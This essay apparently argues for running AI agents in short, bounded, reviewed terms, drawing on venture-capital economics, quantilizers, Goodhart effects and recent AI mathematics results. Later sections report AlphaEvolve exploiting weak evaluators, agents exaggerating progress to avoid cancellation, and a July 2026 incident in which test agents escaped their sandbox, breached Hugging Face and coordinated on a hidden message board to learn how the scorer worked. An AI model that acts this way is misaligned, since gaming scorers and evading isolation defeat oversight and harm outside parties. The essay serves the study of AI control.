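Limiting each attempt can do more harm than limiting the total. For example, if a mathematical proof takes $500 of computing, ten agents that each start from nothing with $100 will not find it, but five could be enough if each passes its notes to the next. Investors handle this problem with staged financing, where each instalment is limited but the company keeps what it has built. For AI agents, the harm from a small budget depends on how much of one agent's work the next can use.

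### A deadline or a renewable term

Neumann's growth model on Reaction Wheel, in which companies grow steadily until a random exit, gives a rough price for a time limit. With continuous growth of 0.26 a year and an average wait of four years, selling everything at a fixed date has these effects:

| Date of sale | Companies still held | Highest possible multiple | Average multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
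| After 4 years | 37% | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| After 10 years | 8% | 13.5x | 3.7x |
| After 20 years | 0.7% | 181x | 6.8x |

A renewable four-year term gives the owner the same chance to stop after four years as a fixed one, but it doesn't cap the multiple at 2.8x. If reviewers renewed a random half of the remaining companies every four years and sold the rest at their current value, the average multiple would be 3.2x. If they renewed nine out of ten, it would be about 18x. These averages are probably too high, because the model has no upper limit on growth, but they show that a few mistaken refusals to renew do much less damage than a fixed end date.

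Deadlines also change which projects are worth starting. In Neumann's example, patents that take 20 years on average to pay off need to grow by about 10% a year to produce a tail index of 0.5. To get the same tail with an average wait of five years, an investor would have to find projects that grow by nearly 50% a year. An AI agent with a short deadline would likewise have reason to choose quick projects over slow ones with larger payoffs.

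### Who needs the long-term ambition

If agents work in short, renewable terms, a project can have a more ambitious goal than any agent working on it. An agent might spend a week testing one approach, write up the results and stop. The people in charge would then decide whether the next agent should continue. They would need to remember why the project mattered and recognise progress long before the project succeeded. The scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, so reviewers who looked only at final results would have stopped funding them too early.

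Giving this long-term ambition to the reviewers has a safety benefit. An agent that wants the project to succeed eventually has a reason to exaggerate its progress, because a bad review could end the work. An agent whose goal covers only its own week of work gains nothing if the project is renewed. But it also has no reason to prepare for the next agent unless its instructions include that. Some long projects may also depend on knowledge that is hard to write down for the next agent.

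In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people who keep humans in charge of decisions will lose to those who don't. A tool AI only gives information or advice, like a map service that suggests a route, while an agent AI acts on its own. Users mostly want the AI to act, because they would rather arrive at their destination than receive good directions.

Human approval also slows a fast system. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a task and a person takes one hour to review it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster, and the review takes up more than 90% of the time. People may also stop adding anything useful. In the computer-assisted chess tournaments Gwern describes, humans at first improved on the programs' choices, but from around 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes.

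Gwern also argues that acting makes AI systems more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to think will learn more than one that only studies a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves and reached a professional level, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also always behave like a tool by taking no action, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool.

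These are good arguments for letting AI systems act, but much weaker ones for giving them unlimited goals. AlphaGo, for example, needed only the goal of winning a game. The delay from human review also matters much less when people review a week's work at once instead of approving every step.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) make a more direct case for open-ended systems in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if there are always later ones that are harder to predict from what the observer knows now, and learnable if studying more of the earlier ones makes the later ones easier to predict. A television showing random noise is not novel in this sense, because once the observer knows the pattern of the noise, there is nothing more to learn.

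Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it would have to outdo people, who gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. They doubt that an AI could learn this efficiently from a dataset collected in advance, since an open-ended system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced.

The paper's definition of open-endedness concerns what a whole system produces, not the goals of the agents in it. One of its examples is POET, which trains a population of agents, each paired with a simulated environment that gradually changes. POET sometimes moves agents between environments, and some agents eventually solve environments that could not be solved by training on them directly. Each agent only has to solve its current environment. The example therefore supports open-ended search, but it doesn't show that any single agent needs an open-ended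 goal.

Hughes and colleagues also consider open-ended systems hard to control. Many have no well-defined objective that a designer could adjust, and they are unpredictable by design. No one has yet worked out how to steer such a system without ending its open-endedness.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that there is little practical reason to build general, self-directed agents. Customers and armies want particular services, such as a design, a proof or a diagnosis. Separate AI systems could provide these services, and others could develop new ones. Developers could test each system separately and have independent systems look for faults in each other's work, which is harder with a single agent that does everything.

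Drexler concedes that the same services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and he expects someone to build general agents unless others actively prevent it. His model is also less suited to an owner who simply wants more money. Someone still has to decide what to do with a collection of services, so that owner may prefer an agent that finds its own way to earn money. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are already making their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

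Even a tool could lead its users towards agents. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan that its owner's resources allow. Those resources include the AI itself, so the paper argues that the best plan may be to let it act. The argument depends on asking for the best plan, since many adequate plans don't involve handing over control.

### Choosing from the top 10%

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between maximising and imitating people. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantilizer, which works as follows:

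1. Start with a base distribution of actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by their expected value.
3. Choose at random from the top 10%, keeping the base distribution's relative odds.

The quantilizer chooses any plan at most ten times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a disaster, at most one in 100,000 of the quantilizer's plans will. Choosing from the top 1% of plans instead of the top 10% raises the limit from ten times to a hundred.

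If the values of the actions follow a power law, the benefit is easy to compare with this limit:

| Choice | Average value at k = 1.3 | Average value at k = 2 | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 5.9 times the base average | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Top 1% | 35 times | 10 times | 100 times |

A heavier tail makes stronger selection more rewarding, but as long as k is above 1, the limit on harm rises faster than the benefit as selection gets stronger. *When to use quantilization* explains that the method is still attractive when the harm is unknown, because it achieves the highest expected value of all methods with the same limit on how often they take any given action.

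Keeping the best of 100 independent attempts has almost the same properties as choosing from the top 1%. Any particular result is at most 100 times as likely to be kept as it is to come from a single attempt. At k = 1.3, the average return is 136x, close to the 150x from choosing from the top 1%. A company that runs many limited agents and keeps the best result therefore gets a similar guarantee, provided that a single attempt is safe enough.

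That proviso is the main weakness. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the base distribution must be one we could sample many times without ever getting a bad result, and that nobody knows how to specify one explicitly. The guarantee also covers only one decision, so the risk accumulates over thousands of decisions. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

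The same limit applies to breakthroughs. If people would try a brilliant but strange plan once in a million decisions, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% would try it at most once in 10,000. But if handing the task to a maximiser is also rare in the base distribution, the quantilizer would rarely do that either, whereas a satisficer might.

### When the score is wrong

All these calculations assume that the agent can measure value correctly. If it can't, a search for extreme results may mostly find options whose value it has greatly overestimated.

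Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets a bogus score, unrelated to its true value, from a power law with k = 1.3. The other scores are correct. The table shows what the company gets if it picks at random among the results above a given score, for true values with k = 2 and with k = 3:

| Score above | Bogus, k = 2 | Average true value, k = 2 | Bogus, k = 3 | Average true value, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
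| 10 | 5% | 19 | 34% | 10 |
| 100 | 20% | 160 | 96% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 56% | 882 | 99.9% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 2,714 | Almost 100% | 1.7 |

In both cases most of the top scores are errors, because errors have the heavier tail. Aiming higher is still worthwhile at k = 2, because the few real successes are so valuable, but it is counterproductive at k = 3. There, results that score above 10,000 are barely better than the average attempt, which is worth 1.5.

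Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for scores that equal the true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, selecting options that score above a threshold eventually gains nothing as the threshold rises. For two power laws, this requires the true value's tail index to exceed the error's by more than 1. If the errors are light-tailed enough and true value has no upper limit, selection keeps finding better results as the threshold rises. They note that selecting above a threshold could describe a satisficer that chooses randomly among acceptable actions, so a satisficer with a very high target has the same problem as a maximiser.

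Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its original behavior. They show that this penalty may not help when scores are heavy-tailed. If a model gives an answer that scores a million once in every thousand attempts, its average score rises by about 1,000, although 99.9% of its behavior is unchanged.

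Kwa and colleagues got more reassuring results from their experiments. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two reward models, and 16,000 strings written by a language model with one of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with an extreme score, but using the best example 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.03. The two reward models were small or medium-sized, so this is weak evidence about the systems used to train today's agents. The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice.

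One proposed remedy is to cap the agent's reward. At k = 1.3, a cap of 10 loses 39% of the value if the scores are right, but if extreme scores are mostly errors, the cap removes the agent's reason to look for them.

Another remedy is an independent check. In the example with k = 2, a test that caught 90% of the bogus scores and passed every real success would cut the share of scores above 1,000 that are bogus from 56% to 11%. The test has to fail for different reasons than the score does, so a second AI model trained on the same ratings might accept the same errors.

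Startups eventually face a check of this kind. Investors can overvalue a company for years, but customers still have to buy its product, and someone has to pay for its shares. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a clinical trial of a drug or a computer-checked proof of a theorem. A business strategy or a policy proposal may have no comparable test until someone carries it out. An agent can act on a faulty score thousands of times before a slow check reveals the error. The case for a low ceiling or a short term is therefore strongest where reliable checks are slow or missing.

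## What AI systems searching for discoveries have found so far

The clearest evidence on AI discovery comes from mathematics, partly because a computer-checked proof is one of the few tests that can quickly expose a bad result. Even in mathematics, the reported results depend on who chose the problems and whether anyone counted the failures.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, published a test based on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain how they built it. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, picking those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

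An AI agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, which ended after $300 of computing or 72 hours. The agent had no internet access, only an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A separate program checked that the agent had proved the exact statement required without adding assumptions. The goal was limited, as were spending and time, because an agent gained nothing by going beyond a valid proof.

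GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at more than $220,000, for five solutions in total:

| Spending | Cost | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | About $20,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
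| Additional attempts | About $200,000 | 3 | $67,000 |
| All attempts | About $220,000 | 5 | $44,000 |

These figures make the additional attempts look like better value than they were. Epoch didn't yet know Astra's prices during the first run, so the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run for $405, which was over the limit and didn't count. At actual cost, the first run solved three problems for about $37,000, or $12,000 each. If the $220,000 total includes all of that money, the rest paid for only two more solutions, at roughly $90,000 each.

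Larger budgets therefore found more, but at a rising price. The individual results suggest why:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on five problems and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others, so repeated attempts at one problem were not like fresh draws from a distribution. For most of the problems, the obstacle seems to have been the model's ability, which another try doesn't change.

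Luck mattered more on the problems in between. Astra solved problem 548 for $363, after spending more than that on it in the first run and failing. Another try may have helped more than a higher spending limit did. But Epoch changed the budgets and the agent's setup together, so their effects can't be separated.

A different model may have helped more than either. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page. Many of the new solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model.

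### Counting the failures

A month before Epoch's test, OpenAI announced ten new results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the solutions cost about $2,000 in computing to find, or $200 each. That is a fiftieth of the cost per solution in Epoch's first run, but the estimate appears to leave out failed attempts.

The cheapest successful attempts at Epoch's five solved problems cost $1,586 in total. Reporting only those attempts would make the search look about 140 times cheaper than it was, just as a venture fund that listed only its winners would mislead investors.

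Success rates were also low in earlier counts that included failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026, a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems had a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on easier problems. Adamczewski and Bloom also cite a proof-searching agent that resolved nine of 353 statements, but those nine results unambiguously settled only four problems.

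### AlphaEvolve

Many useful problems have no single right answer, only better and worse ones. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025, for problems of this kind. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores the program's output.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
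3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and AlphaEvolve stores the promising ones for later rounds.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it again matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several.

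The value of the improvements varied widely. One raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central sphere in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Another was a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres, which according to DeepMind recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The scheduling rule may well be worth more money than all the mathematical results combined, though money doesn't measure their value to mathematicians.

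AlphaEvolve's goal is open-ended in one sense, because no target score counts as good enough. But people choose the problem and how to score solutions, and the system can only write programs for the evaluator to test. A search can therefore keep looking for better solutions without any agent choosing its own projects.

The approach also depends on a sound evaluator. Georgiev and his co-authors found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in the scoring. For instance, if an evaluator checked a condition only at a finite set of points, the system could find a solution that met the condition at those points but violated it elsewhere. The researchers had to tighten the evaluators, which is feasible when people know what a valid solution looks like.

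### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

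On this account, the release came mostly from thousands of short, separate attempts rather than from an agent free to explore mathematics. If each group of results corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the attempts produced something worth publishing. This figure isn't comparable with Astra's 3%, because some results are only partial progress and nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the 4,000 problems were.

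It is also unclear who chose the questions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae also reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model had more freedom to choose its goals than the single-prompt description suggests.

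OpenAI did not disclose the prompts or the computing time used for each problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland therefore advised treating claims about single agents as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions to the standard procedure, one of them a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

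### What anyone has verified

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release came with a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

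Together these make up at least 2.4% of the manuscripts, and the share could rise because experts have not yet reviewed the rest. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors.

If a careful review takes an expert 20 hours, one person would need about seven years of full-time work to review all 722 manuscripts. Some are also very hard to read. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician told a colleague that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected the paper on one of his favourite problems because it was unintelligible.

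Lean reduces this work without eliminating it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven problems with a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the argument in the paper, so the computer had not checked that argument. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

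Outsiders can't yet check some claims at all. On 26 October OpenAI announced a partial result on another of the prize problems, but it gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

### Larger budgets for a single problem

Spending on the Navier–Stokes project was far less restricted than on the October release. OpenAI used a large group of agents, which took 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The computing reportedly cost millions of dollars. Two mathematicians working on the same problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million. OpenAI denied the allegations.

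If the $15 million figure is right, it would pay for 50,000 attempts at $300 each. At the success rate of Epoch's first run, these would solve about 1,500 problems. But mathematicians may not have that many suitable problems, the easiest would be solved first, and some may need a single long effort. OpenAI hasn't reported how its model did on Navier–Stokes with a small budget, so the project doesn't show that the large budget was necessary.

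People still chose the agents' single, fixed goal, so the project provides evidence about raising the limit on the stake but little about removing the limit on the goal.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, was even more closely involved in a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he announced on 20 November. He credited the company's AI model Claude with the crucial steps. The work took about six weeks under his guidance, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle*. He released only Lean code because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Reviewers still had to confirm that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof rests on no hidden assumptions.

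By 2 December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) treated the hypothesis as proven. The November news reports mention no outside confirmation, so it is safer to call this a claimed proof. If the proof holds up, it will be an example of a very ambitious project in which a person set the goal and directed the work throughout.

### How unequal the discoveries are

Nobody has yet estimated a tail index for the value of AI discoveries. Most are only months old, and the usual measures, such as citations, take years to accumulate.

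The differences are clearly large, though. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* that some Erdős problems stayed open for decades because nobody had seriously tried them. Problem 1 in Epoch's test, by contrast, dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Before Astra, the best construction had brought the largest number down to 22% of 2^n. Astra showed that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

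Some results also lead to others. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution whose techniques helped solve other important problems within days. An isolated answer that no one can understand is worth much less, even if a computer has confirmed it.

Originality also affects a result's value, and it is hard to judge. Scientific American reported that experts found that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August announcement used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

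Mathematicians disagree about whether one famous result outweighs hundreds of lesser ones. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the October release surpassed the Navier–Stokes solution. If he is right, many short attempts produced more value than one enormous effort by the same model. But this is one person's opinion, given before outsiders had checked most of the manuscripts.

### Research projects and small businesses

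Agents have done worse on projects where success is harder to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

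Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original researchers may have favoured their own approach. Still, the result suggests that agents can carry out experiments without being able to tell which findings are worth reporting. In Epoch's test the agents didn't need that judgement, because Bloom had already chosen questions worth answering.

MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a 2024 paper by a former student, which claimed large gains from AI in materials discovery, so the paper can't be used as evidence here.

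Running a business is a still broader task because the agent has to decide what to sell and at what price. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude lost money during the first month or so, selling metal cubes for less than they had cost and letting customers talk it into discounts.

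In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The business had expanded to other offices and now had few loss-making weeks. Employees could still persuade the agents to consider bad deals, including a contract to buy onions in advance at a fixed price, which US law prohibits.

Project Vend shows that an agent can pursue a loosely defined goal for months, and that tools and procedures improve its results. But an office shop has little chance of a very large success, so the project can't show whether an open-ended agent would find the rare opportunities that dominate venture returns. The models it used are also at least a year old.

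### Whether many attempts are really separate

Running many agents works best if they try different things. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked a language model for 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates.

With a tail index of 1.3, the largest of 4,000 independent draws is typically about ten times the largest of 200. A company that paid for 4,000 ideas and got 200 distinct ones would therefore lose about 90% of the value it expected from the best idea. A venture portfolio whose startups all depend on one market has a similar problem.

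Better instructions can make a model's ideas more varied. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 to suggest new products for students. Its ideas were more alike than those from a group of people, but telling the model to work through the task in steps removed most of the difference.

Proofs may be less repetitive. Adamczewski and Bloom compared Astra's 12 solutions to problems 1, 74 and 126 and counted seven distinct arguments, though they call this a superficial first look. But all 12 came from the same model, and every attempt failed on most of the other problems, so agents that find different proofs can still fail on the same problems.

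### Whether good ideas survive execution

A company that generates thousands of ideas can carry out only a few. Experts seem to misjudge ideas from AI, much as the students in the brainstorming experiment misjudged their own.

In their 2024 study, Si and his co-authors found that expert reviewers rated AI research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. A follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested what happened when people carried the ideas out:

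1. The researchers recruited 43 experts and gave each of them an idea at random, from either a person or an AI.
2. Each expert spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper.
3. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers.

AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. This erased the AI ideas' lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Because the experts were randomly assigned to ideas, differences in their ability are unlikely to explain this.

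The ideas came from a 2024 model and were only about language technology, so current systems may do better. But the experiment is a real example of the problem with faulty scores, because a company that funded the AI ideas with the highest early ratings would often have been disappointed. Funding a small test of each idea first, as venture investors do, would have worked better.

### The missing comparison

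None of these cases compares an open-ended agent with many bounded ones on the same budget. They differ in almost everything else as well:

| Case | One attempt | Who chose the problem | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's Erdős test | $300 or 72 hours | Bloom | Lean proof |
| AlphaEvolve | A search through many programs | Researchers | Automatic score |
| October manuscripts | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | OpenAI, or perhaps the model | Lean proof for about 42% of main results |
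| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, reportedly millions of dollars | OpenAI | Lean proof that differs from the paper |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A research project | Authors of two papers | Judgement of those authors |
| Project Vend | Months of running a shop | Anthropic | Profit or loss |

The successes are mostly in mathematics and programming, where people can state a goal precisely and a computer can check the answer. Most came from agents with a single fixed task. This could mean that fixed tasks are better suited to discovery, or only that developers have mostly used agents where success is easiest.

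A fair test could use Epoch's method. One set of agents would get $300 for each problem, while a single agent with the same total budget could choose which problems to pursue and when to give up. Both would use the same model and proof checker. If one approach solved 3% of the problems and the other 6%, researchers would need about 400 problems for the difference to reach twice the typical error from chance. At $300 per problem for each approach, the whole test would cost about $240,000, slightly more than Epoch has already spent.

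Such a test would count solutions without measuring their value. If a few discoveries are worth more than all the others combined, even 400 problems could be too few to show which approach finds those few.

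## When a bet can lose more than its stake

A test that measured the value of every discovery would still leave out the damage that agents do while searching. Venture investors' accounts also leave out harm to others, since limited liability and small first rounds cap what a fund can lose but not the damage a startup can do.

### A profitable bet that makes society poorer

Suppose a bet costs 1 and has a 5% chance of paying 40. The average payoff is 2, so the investor gains 1 on average. Now suppose the project also has a 1% chance of harming outsiders by 300, whether or not it succeeds. Outsiders then lose 3 on average, so society as a whole loses an average of 2 per bet.

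The victims could sue the company, but the company would be worthless 95% of the time. Even if they took the whole 40 whenever the company both succeeded and caused harm, the investor's average gain would fall only from 1 to 0.98.

Making many such bets is safer for the investor and more dangerous for everyone else:

| Independent bets | Chance that the investor loses money | Chance of at least one harm of 300 | Average result for society |
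|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% | −2 |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | −20 |
| 100 | 12% | 63% | −200 |
| 1,000 | Below 0.01% | Over 99.99% | −2,000 |

An investor with 100 bets needs only three winners to make a profit, because the winners pay for the failures. But if one project harms people, the success of the others does not compensate those people.

Harms can also be very unequal in size. If they follow a power law with k = 1.3, the worst of 1,000 harms will typically be about six times as bad as the worst of 100. Other projects benefit outsiders, as a new vaccine does, and investors may make too few of those bets. Investors can't tell from their own profits whether a project harms or benefits outsiders.

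### Risks with other people's money

People also take risks at the expense of those they have contracts with. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed how owners who have borrowed money can gain by gambling with it. Suppose a company owes its lender 10 and can choose between two projects. One pays 12 for certain, and the other pays 20 or 2 with equal chance, an average of 11.

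| Project | Owner's average | Lender's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Risky | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The owner prefers the risky project even though it is worth less overall. Lenders know this, so they charge more interest or restrict what the company may do. People who live near a chemical plant usually have no contract with the company that would let them ask for payment for the risk or limits on what it does.

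An AI agent with a fixed budget could have a similar incentive. If it has money for one more attempt and no valid result yet, it loses nothing by trying something reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) links such conflicts to AI agents whose resource limits differ from those of the people they act for.

Fund managers bear little of the loss from a failed bet, because they take a share of the profits but put in little of their own money. Harm to outsiders doesn't reduce that share.

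Founders, by contrast, can't spread their work over 100 companies. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied founders of venture-backed companies, who typically accept a below-market salary in return for shares. These founders received an average of $5.8 million when their company went public or was sold, but almost three-quarters received nothing.

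Hall and Woodward calculated that this gamble is worth only slightly more than zero to a fairly cautious founder, someone who would refuse a coin flip that would either double their wealth or cut it by more than a third. In a 2008 version of the paper, which used a lower average payoff of $4.4 million, they found that a founder this cautious with less than $0.7 million would be better off in a salaried job. If ten founders pooled their shares, the chance of getting nothing would fall from about 75% to about 6%.

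They conclude that startups attract people who are wealthier, less worried about risk and more optimistic about their products. This helps explain why anyone takes the job, but it also means the people in charge may be unusually likely to underestimate what could go wrong.

### When exaggeration pays

Searching for extreme winners also rewards founders who exaggerate. Suppose a startup has a 2% chance of returning 100x. If its founder convinces investors that the chance is 5%, the shares look two and a half times as valuable. The startup will probably fail either way, so investors can't tell from its failure whether the founder lied.

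Theranos, a US company founded in 2003, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with fraud in 2018 and said it had raised more than $700 million while exaggerating what its technology could do. Theranos told investors it would earn more than $100 million in revenue in 2014, but it earned little more than $100,000. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

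Investors in Theranos could lose only what they had put in, but patients had relied on its blood tests, and in 2016 the company voided two years of results from its own machines. Much of its money came from wealthy families instead of venture funds, so it was not a typical venture investment. Still, it shows how the promise of an enormous success can attract money long before anyone has checked the product.

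### The Hugging Face break-in

AI agents can harm outsiders even when their task is narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the environment's controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main model was for internal research only, so the incident isn't typical of the agents customers use.

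The agents' goal seems to have concerned only the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to help them pass it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked. Neither account suggests the agents sought money or power.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the agents used a secret message board to work together. By METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. A company that runs many limited agents relies on them staying separate, because limits on each agent don't cap what the group can do if the agents can combine their work.

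OpenAI could have acted earlier. The agent behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in had emerged more than two months before it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Regular reviews, like a venture investor's milestones, prevent harm only if someone notices the problem and stops the work.

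The incident shows that agents need a secure limit on what they can reach, even when their task is narrow. One incident is not enough to tell whether agents with open-ended goals would have done more damage.

### Liability and insurance

One remedy is to make whoever causes harm pay for it, but this works poorly when they can't afford to. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. The person will treat that accident exactly like one that does $30,000 of damage. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, and then spend too little on safety.

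How much care a company takes also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a company with assets of 30 makes the bet with a 1% chance of harm, and a precaution costing 0.2 would halve that chance:

| Choice | Average cost under strict liability | Average cost under negligence |
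|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Precaution | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The precaution costs 0.2 and prevents an average of 1.5 in harm, so society would gain 1.3. But the company takes the precaution only under the negligence rule, because doing so frees it from all liability. The company then has no reason to avoid the bet itself, which still does an average of 1.5 in harm.

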